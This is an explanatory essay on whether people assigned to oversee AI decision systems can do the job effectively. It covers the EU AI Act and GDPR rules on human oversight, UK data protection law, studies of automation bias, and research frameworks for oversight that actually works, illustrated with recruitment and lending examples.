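# Whether people assigned to oversee AI systems can do the job

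## The job the law gives to human overseers

Human oversight is the work of people, called overseers, who are assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene when its behaviour or output creates a risk. European and British law relies on overseers where software helps to decide who gets a job, a loan, a benefit or a visa. The EU's data protection directive of 1995 already gave people a right not to be subject to certain purely automated decisions. Two newer laws now matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions in which no person has really taken part. The EU AI Act of 2024 requires systems it classes as "high-risk" to be designed for human oversight.

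Suppose a recruiter has one vacancy, 400 applications and one seven-hour working day to review them. A tool has scored each applicant from 0 to 100 based on their CV and sorted the list. The recruiter can open any file, and the employer has said that the ranking is a recommendation and the recruiter makes the decision. But there is only about a minute for each applicant, so the recruiter will probably read the top of the list closely and the bottom hardly at all. The ranking then determines the outcome for the applicant in 350th place, despite the employer's instruction.

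This recruiter is a reviewer, an overseer who checks individual decisions or recommendations, usually one at a time. A reviewer has a file to look at and a definite question to answer, such as whether this person should get an interview, and a mistake harms one applicant.

Someone else in the company may have the job of supervising the tool while it runs, without reviewing individual applicants. Suppose that after a software update the tool starts giving low scores to everyone whose CV arrives as a scanned image. Any one low score looks plausible, so the supervisor has to notice a change in the pattern of scores. This depends on situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It is also hard to sustain, because people become worse at detecting rare events during prolonged monitoring, an effect called the vigilance decrement.

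Approving the actions of an AI agent is yet another kind of work. An agent carries out a task in many steps, using other software. A recruiting agent might search a database of candidates, write to some of them, book interviews and send rejections, stopping before certain steps to ask the recruiter for permission. The recruiter then judges an action before it happens, often without seeing the steps that led to it, and some actions can't be undone, such as sending a rejection letter that the applicant has since read.

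The law fits these three jobs unevenly. Its drafters had reviewers and supervisors in mind, and regulators are only now working out how to handle agents. In October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked companies for evidence about agents on six themes, including automated decision-making. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the document is not binding, but that the answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

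### What Article 14 asks for

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For the ranking tool, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the employer. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as consolidated to 27 July 2026, puts the duty first on the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article also lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

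Overseers must understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies and unexpected performance. Our recruiter would need to know, for instance, that the provider tested the tool on applicants for office jobs and never checked how it treats career breaks. Most of that knowledge can only come from the provider. A supervisor is better placed to monitor the system than a reviewer, who may never see enough cases together to recognise an anomaly.

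Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing other information. This is a modest standard, because a person can be aware of the tendency and still have it. A recruiter may pass a quiz on automation bias, for example, and still follow a system's ranking of candidates without weighing other information. Experiments can test whether awareness changes what people do, but the article's requirement applies either way.

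Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using any available interpretation tools. For example, an applicant's score of 82 could estimate later job performance, the chance that the employer's past recruiters would have invited the applicant to interview, or how closely the CV matches the advertisement. The recruiter needs to know which of these it estimates, and whether the difference between 82 and 79 is meaningful.

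Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An overseer overrides a system by rejecting, changing or reversing its decision or recommendation. Of the five abilities, this is the easiest to build into software. A provider only has to add a field where the recruiter can enter a different result, though whether the recruiter dares to use it depends mostly on the employer.

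Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For a ranking tool, this could mean that applications wait in a queue and nobody receives an automatic rejection in the meantime. A safe state is less obvious for an agent halfway through a task. It may have already sent half the interview invitations, and stopping it would leave the remaining candidates without one.

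Article 14 therefore requires the provider to *enable* people to do these things. It contains no measure of success, such as the share of wrong outputs an overseer must catch. A provider could argue that a clear manual, a well-designed screen and a working stop control are enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* treats this as an unsolved problem: it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer has recognised automation bias, and compliance tests will be complex to develop.

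Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other rule in Article 14 specifies a number of overseers. A wide exemption lifts the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to someone being detained.

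### What the deployer must add

The employer has to give the recruiter time and the standing to contradict a ranking that management has paid for, because the provider cannot. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Competence and training concern what the overseer knows, and authority concerns what the overseer may do. "Support" is the vaguest of the four words and the only one that could cover time, staffing and help with difficult cases. The Act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per person, and it lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. An employer who gives the recruiter a minute per applicant therefore breaks no explicit rule. A regulator would have to argue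 that a minute is not "necessary support", and would need evidence about what a person can do in that time.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system's operation. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must keep the system's automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and a deployer whose high-risk system helps make decisions about people must tell those people about it.

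### When these duties begin

None of this binds the recruiter's employer yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, which includes recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up supervisory bodies in the member states.

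The new dates still stood in October 2026, when the European Parliament's research service updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025). By then the European standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to comply, so the missing standards matter to anyone who wants to know what adequate oversight looks like. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on how Articles 14 and 26 apply. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published a separate document on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

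A rule on existing systems may matter more than the delay. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. An employer that buys the ranking tool in 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore keep using it after December of that year without any duty under Article 26. The Act is stricter about systems intended for public authorities, setting a final deadline of 2 August 2030. The law firm Cooley lists 2030 as the deadline for public-authority systems in general, but the Act sets that deadline in the paragraph about systems already in use, where it reads more naturally as a limit on their exemption.

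Under the Omnibus, providers and deployers only have to take measures that support "AI literacy" among their staff; they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, points out that the specific competence and training requirements for overseers of high-risk systems remain.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The GDPR already applies to the recruiter. It does not require anyone to appoint an overseer, but Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view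 and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. This gives companies a reason to put somebody at the end of the process and call that person the decision-maker. Joint guidelines from European data protection authorities, quoted in the Dutch authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Meaningful human involvement is therefore the legal test for whether a person took part in a decision or only approved it as a formality.

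The Court of Justice of the EU tightened the rule in December 2023, in Case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether a person will repay. A woman was refused a loan after the lender received her score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain it. SCHUFA gave her only general information, arguing that it merely supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding on the contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was produced.

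If the recruiter nearly always follows the tool's ranking, the ranking may legally be the decision, even if the recruiter makes the final click. The German court had described a practice in which a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice did not say how often a person must depart from the score before their reliance on it stops being strong, so it is unclear how far the ruling extends. Frequency is also an awkward test, because a recruiter who carefully checks an excellent tool's rankings would rarely depart from them.

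The Digital Omnibus on AI amends the AI Act and the EU's rules on aviation and machinery, and leaves Article 22 unchanged. In a separate bill in November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed.

### The British version

The UK has already replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. They generally permit significant automated decisions, with safeguards, whereas Article 22 prohibited them with narrow exceptions.

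Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Under Article 22C, an organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it, let them make representations, provide human intervention and allow them to contest the result. Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

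The law therefore treats human involvement before a decision differently from review after it. If a reviewer takes a meaningful part before the decision is made, Articles 22A to 22D do not apply. Otherwise, the applicant gains a right to have a person look at the case afterwards. An employer that overestimates its recruiter's involvement deprives applicants of that right without noticing. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO found that many employers who automate recruitment probably do make solely automated decisions.

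The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (draft, 31 March 2026) says that the person involved should review the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the result, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision.

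The ICO wants meaningful human involvement in every decision. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have had no human involvement. The review has to happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system or entering the data does not count. The organisation should keep a record of how the human took part. By this standard, the recruiter's work on the top thirty applicants may well be meaningful, but the rejections of the other 370 are solely automated. The ICO gives online recruitment without meaningful human involvement as an example of a decision with significant effects, so those 370 people would be entitled to the safeguards.

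The draft is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in preparation, gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still called the guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". The ICO is keeping the older version available until the new one is published. The criteria are good evidence of how the regulator reads the new articles, but they do not bind courts.

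### How much must the reviewer know?

The British and Dutch regulators agree on most of this but differ slightly on what information a reviewer needs. Both give the example of an employee who clocks in late. In the example from the ICO, the British regulator, an automated system flags repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews that data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. In the Dutch example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer, and the assessor notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment on the day of the late arrival.

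Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, says the human assessor should consider all the relevant data, which can be more than the algorithm processed. If the assessor has no room to judge whether further information matters, the decision may still count as solely automated. The ICO's list refers only to the data and factors "on which the decision was based". The Dutch reading seems better on this point, because a reviewer limited to the system's own inputs can catch a mistake in its reasoning but not a gap in its information. For example, an HR manager can confirm from clock data that an employee was late, but needs more information to judge whether a warning is fair.

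The Dutch authority published its document as a consultation draft in March 2025 and acknowledges that nobody has fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. The draft is still the more practical of the two documents because it covers working conditions: the order in which the screen presents information, routine, workload, timing, support, and whether anyone tests the arrangement. It also describes pressures that a list of formal powers would miss. In one example, an assessor leaves an interview convinced that a candidate lacks leadership qualities, but starts to doubt this after seeing that an algorithm gave the candidate a 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. The number looks more exact than the assessor's own impression. In another, a firm that handles insurance claims tells its assessors not to decide for the policyholder too often, even though they formally have the authority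 to approve any claim.

### Being present and being able to act

Two recruiters with the same tool, job title and button can work under different conditions. One sees the score before anything else and has a minute per applicant. This recruiter must justify in writing every departure from the ranking, but not decisions to follow it, and has a manager who counts the departures. The other reads a summary of the application before seeing the score, can phone an applicant about a puzzling gap, has time set aside for doubtful cases, and can hold back the rejection letters until the doubts are settled.

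Both are present, but only the second is able to act, meaning that this recruiter could find out that the ranking is wrong about someone and do something about it before the letter goes out. That requires several things at once, and lacking any one of them can make the others useless. A reviewer with full authority can do little without seeing what the system overlooked, and even one who sees it may find that the letters went out overnight. The same is true of other kinds of overseer. A supervisor may have a stop button but no display showing when to press it, and a person approving an agent's actions may be able to choose "allow" or "deny" without being able to tell which files the action will change.

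An inspector who looked only at the paperwork would have trouble telling the two recruiters apart. The log shows a name, a time and a confirmed decision for each. If the tool is usually right, both will also have agreed with it nearly every time.

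## The case that people cannot do this job

### Checking a machine that does the job better

The objection is older than the AI systems that critics now raise it against. It comes from industrial plants like those Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where computers had taken over much of the routine control. Operators who had run the process by hand instead watched the computers, ready to take over if something went wrong.

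Bainbridge, a psychologist, called monitoring an automatic system "an impossible task" and saw a contradiction in asking operators to do it. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. Where engineers can write out the rules for a decision in full, the computer applies them faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should settle which results to accept.

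Automation also removes the practice that the task depends on. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. That expert will have to take over when something is wrong with the plant and controlling it takes more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and people mostly acquire it by running the plant and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never have.

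Even a skilled operator needs time to learn what a process is doing before stepping in. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to act on a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. Operators can't avoid this problem by watching constantly, because even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

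The same problem occurs in hiring. A recruiter who has worked from ranked lists for five years has had little practice at comparing applicants without one, and a recruiter who joined after the tool arrived may have had none. Better machines don't remove the problem. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that Bainbridge's ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

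### Green's argument about the law

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, used this kind of evidence to criticize the policies themselves. Green searched for recent legislation on AI and privacy, followed up academic articles and news stories, and added documents on two controversial American uses of algorithms. These were the scoring of criminal defendants and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The search produced 41 documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance and 10 documents on the two American cases.

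Green then sorted them by the main principle each relied on. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen require that a person keep discretion over the decision, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". The argument doesn't depend on these counts, which describe this collection and not the world's laws. Green had sought out the ten American documents because the tools were controversial, and all ten fall into the discretion group.

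The argument starts from the premise that governments use human oversight as a condition for adopting algorithms they would not trust alone. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool.

Green next argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages the use of token reviewers. A right to human review afterwards helps only those who know about it and can pursue it, and by then the decision may already have harmed them.

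Giving people real discretion does not solve the problem either, because they tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Police in London judged face matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, frequently to detain people the tool would have released. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

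Green finds that the policies set three requirements for "meaningful" involvement. Reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, but most already can. They must understand the system, but explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. They must weigh all the relevant information, but automation bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the output. Green does cite one contrary study, in which Allegheny's staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

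Finally, a safeguard that fails can be worse than none, because it reassures people whose doubts might have stopped the system. The Wisconsin court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that if scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they do, the court's reassurance is false. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when the public objected.

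### Who takes the blame

Oversight also gives an organisation somebody to blame. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false face match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work and said the technology had not failed.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

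One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose instead of lowering it. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft. Neither pilot at the controls could feel through them what the other was doing. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. News coverage concentrated on the crew's confusion, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Elish acknowledges that the pilots made the fatal mistakes but argues that the automation had in many ways primed them to.

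In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its safety driver had been looking down before the impact. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

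Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was held responsible, partly because months of inquiry had traced the fault to software before the press covered the story. Elish's cases are famous accidents, so they can show how blame reaches an operator but not how often it does. The risk remains with newer systems. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements can fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

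### Laws that do not say what the person is for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) traces many of these failures to a mistaken assumption by lawmakers. Because people are good with context and machines are fast and consistent, lawmakers assume that a system with both will have all of these strengths. The paper calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combination can fail in ways that neither part would alone, especially when one hands control to the other. In sixteen known crashes, Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off less than a second before impact, leaving the driver formally in charge but with no time to stop the car.

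Crootof and colleagues also describe a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the destroyer USS *John McCain*. The captain had put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards against accidentally transferring steering between stations. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

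Their main complaint is that laws add a person without saying why. They list nine possible reasons:

- correcting the system's errors;
- taking over when it breaks down;
- giving reasons for its decisions;
- respecting the dignity of the people it affects;
- being accountable for the outcome;
- standing in for other people or for human values;
- slowing the process down;
- preserving a job;
- linking the system to its users.

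The recruiter from the previous section would need different things for each purpose on this list. To correct errors, the recruiter needs time, as well as information that the tool lacks. To give rejected applicants reasons, the recruiter needs to understand how the tool ranked them. If the purpose is to slow hiring down, the recruiter only has to work slowly, and if it is to preserve a job, the recruiter only has to be employed. If a law doesn't state which purpose it is meant to serve, nobody can tell whether it has worked.

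Crootof and colleagues agree only partly with Green. They take no position on whether people or machines should make a given decision, and they say "it's hard, but it's doable" to regulate the two together, citing railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

### Green's alternative

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than letting the algorithms run alone. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to justify doing so and get approval from the public or an elected body.

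The agency would first ask whether the algorithm belongs in the decision. Green would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, however accurate the system is. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests. A trustworthy algorithm could largely handle a decision that needs little discretion, and Green warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion, an untrustworthy algorithm should have no part in it. In the mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the algorithm would be used only if rigorous research showed a benefit.

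If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the practitioners who will use the tool, followed by monitoring after launch, for example to check whether overrides differ by race. Until such evidence exists, the agency should assume that its overseers will be ineffective. Article 14 of the AI Act requires much less and sets no measure of success.

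The agency would then publish its case for approval. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's consent before using it. State and federal agencies could adapt the procedure they already use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them.

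### Bad on average, or impossible?

Green's evidence mostly describes how people perform on average in the arrangements researchers have studied. It is a good reason to distrust those arrangements, but it doesn't show that nobody can do the job.

The job is hard because a reviewer can add mistakes as well as correct them. Suppose the tool gets 40 of the 400 applicants wrong. The recruiter's catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the recruiter correctly overrides, is 50%, so review corrects 20 mistakes. The false override rate, the share of right outputs that the recruiter overrides, is 5%, so review also adds 18 mistakes among the other 360 applicants. A day's work therefore reduces the total by only 2. If a better tool gets only 4 applicants wrong, the same recruiter corrects 2 mistakes and adds about 20.

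If the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases and all mistakes are equally costly, review reduces the number of mistakes only when

catch rate × *e* > false override rate × (1 − *e*).

For a reviewer to prevent more errors than they introduce, their catch rate must be more than nine times their false override rate when the machine's error rate is 10%, and more than ninety-nine times when it is 1%. A reviewer of fixed ability is therefore more likely to do harm as the machine improves, which is a numerical form of Bainbridge's irony.

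But a reviewer's ability depends partly on what they know that the tool doesn't. A recruiter who overrides the ranking only after learning something the tool never had, such as the reason for a gap in a CV, may make very few false overrides. Bainbridge's impossible task arises when person and machine work from the same information and the machine uses it better. Green's claim that judging a prediction is harder than making one is likewise persuasive for a judge looking at a risk score and the data behind it, but much less so for an assessor who knows that the late employee was at the dentist.

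Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and suggests remedies that include regular turns at manual control and practice on simulators. On this view, the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. Aviation gives some support to this view. Elish acknowledges that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer overall. Pilots remained in command of these aircraft, but the safety record cannot show how much of the gain is due to them.

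Average error rates can also obscure what people contribute. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, though few of their own solutions would work without it. Comparing a reviewer's answers with a key will capture the harm this variation does but can easily miss its value in unplanned situations. Even poor review can be better than none. An audit of Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when nobody reviewed them, compared with 44% when someone did. The lower rate is still dreadful, and the two sets of cases may have differed.

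Green calls the upper limit of human oversight "an open empirical question" and thinks some improvement is likely. Green also argues that even perfect oversight would help to legitimise unjust systems. That may be a good reason to ban a system, but it has no bearing on whether its overseers are competent. The evidence shows that many existing oversight arrangements are bad. This supports Green's view that an agency proposing another should have to prove it works, more than it supports the conclusion that people cannot do the job.

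### Can institutions judge any better?

The officials who approve an algorithm, like the reviewers who check its decisions, have to judge a system that may outperform them, but their task is easier in some respects. They make one decision about the system instead of hundreds about individuals, they can take months over it, and they can test the system on cases where the right answer is known. A pattern that no reviewer could see in a single file, such as low scores for every scanned CV, should show up in a test of a few thousand files. Officials can also reject the whole system, which a reviewer usually can't.

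Institutions may have worse incentives than individual overseers, though. An agency that wants an algorithm would write the case for it, perhaps with the vendor's help, and a busy council could approve a long technical report as automatically as a tired recruiter approves a ranking. Green describes how the Cambridge procedure runs but offers no evidence that it identifies bad systems, so institutional oversight does not yet meet the standard Green sets for human oversight. The experiments may also mislead, since Green notes that practitioners' responses to an algorithm depend on local details and can change over time. After approval, the agency's staff would have to keep watching for rare problems in a system that mostly works, which Bainbridge thought people did badly.

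Approval in advance also cannot catch individual mistakes. A council might rightly approve a ranking tool that is wrong about one applicant in a hundred, but somebody would still need to notice the four mistakes among our recruiter's 400 applicants.

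## The case that good design and staffing make it possible

Researchers in psychology, law, philosophy and computer science have tried to work out what people need for oversight tasks such as finding four mistakes among 400 applicants. They treat oversight as a job that an organisation can design well or badly, like an air traffic controller's.

### Four conditions and one loan

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably reduce a risk only if some action available to them would avert it (causal power), they know which action that is (epistemic access), they can carry it out (self-control) and they want to (fitting intentions). The paper defines an overseer as effective if and only if all four conditions are met.

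Suppose a bank's scoring tool recommends refusing a loan to a nurse. She left a hospital job for agency work in March, and the tool counted the three weeks between contracts as unemployment. Her income has since risen, so the recommendation is wrong. A loan officer reviews it before the bank replies.

At one bank, the officer reads the payslips, sees the mistake and clicks "approve". But the bank's software automatically refuses anyone below a cut-off score, so the nurse is still refused. This officer lacks causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues call a control like this button a "pseudo-option".

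At a second bank the button works, but the screen shows only a score of 41 and the words "unstable income". The payslips are in a system that the officer can't open. The officer lacks epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation. Two payslips would be enough here, because an overseer doesn't need to know everything.

A third bank puts the payslips on the screen, but this is the officer's ninetieth file of the day and nearly all the earlier recommendations were right. The officer looks at the payslips without taking them in and confirms the refusal. Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the work. If a job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, the fault lies in the job rather than the person. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on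 workshops and research on work design, accordingly recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and autonomy.

The officer at a fourth bank notices the mistake and could correct it, but would have to file a report on the override and would lose part of a bonus if the nurse defaulted. There is no penalty for a wrong refusal, so the officer confirms it. This officer bears the nurse no malice but lacks fitting intentions. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives evidence that such behaviour is common. It describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more inclined to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than an unfair one's. They tended to put the company's interests before fairness, even when those interests were only implied.

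The nurse gets the same letter from all four banks, but each bank has a different problem to fix. Giving officers access to the payslips would solve only the second bank's problem. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder overseers and match them to the four conditions. Time pressure can damage two conditions, because an overseer with a few seconds may not understand a warning and, in extreme cases, may not be able to press the button in time. Accountability may make people more careful because they have to explain their decisions, but it may also deter them from overriding if only overrides require a report.

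The same analysis reveals gaps in Article 14 of the AI Act. The article covers understanding the system's output but doesn't mention its input, which is where things went wrong in the nurse's case. It also barely addresses the overseer's intentions.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. The officer whose "approve" button did nothing is therefore not responsible for the refusal, which is one answer to the misplaced blame that Elish described. People's sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In an experiment on drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one.

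### Dividing the job among several people

A loan officer who sees one file at a time may never learn that the tool misreads every gap between contracts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing oversight among several people. Its framework, which came out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a bank that believed it had met all four of Sterz's conditions would still have to show that it was wrongly refusing fewer applicants.

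The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer includes the work itself, such as choosing whom to interview, and the AI system, its users and the organisation's rules. The oversight layer is the work of controlling the risks, with its own staff, tools and rules. One person can belong to both, like a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also corrects its output. Sterz and colleagues warn that the two roles can conflict. For example, a hiring manager whose job is to invite the best candidates may be reluctant to correct an unfair ranking if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

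Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further, into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. In their hiring example, software transcribes recorded video interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. The hiring manager does the real-time oversight. When a recording is bad, the manager sees a warning and can ignore the score and assess that applicant independently. A technician does the systemic oversight, comparing scores across groups over time, and can stop the software. A compliance officer decides whether the problems the others report amount to unfairness, and can also stop it.

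Subgroups of the paper's authors applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis by filling in a template. The hiring exercise showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which an employer would want to know before launching the system. But the exercises were done on paper, so they can't show that the framework reduces harm.

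Monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Gaube and colleagues compare this to signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until they have enough evidence to act. In the hiring example, the warning has to reach the manager before the rejection goes out. The manager then has to notice it on a busy screen and understand that a bad transcript makes the score unreliable but isn't evidence that the applicant is weak.

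To intervene, an overseer must be capable of acting, which takes authority, skill, willingness and an understanding of the situation. The action must also be feasible, meaning that it is available, addresses the risk and doesn't take too much time or money. A manager who is allowed to assess applicants by hand is capable of intervening, but doing so may not be feasible if half of 400 recordings are bad.

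### Handover, error detection and synergy

Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues present as increasingly demanding. In handover, a radiologist using a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans takes over when the tool fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. Error detection requires the radiologist to notice when a working tool is wrong and decide whether to override it. Synergy also requires the radiologist to rely on the tool when it is right, so that the two together perform better than either would alone.

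Suppose the tool would misread 100 of 1,000 scans and the radiologist, working alone, would misread 150. With a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 2%, the radiologist leaves 40 of the tool's mistakes uncorrected and adds 18. The total of 58 is lower than either would reach alone, so the pair has achieved synergy. If the false override rate is 8%, the radiologist still corrects 60 mistakes but adds 72, for a total of 112. The pair then does better than the radiologist alone but worse than the tool. A hospital might accept this if most of the corrected mistakes were missed bleeds and most of the added ones were false alarms, because a missed bleed can be fatal.

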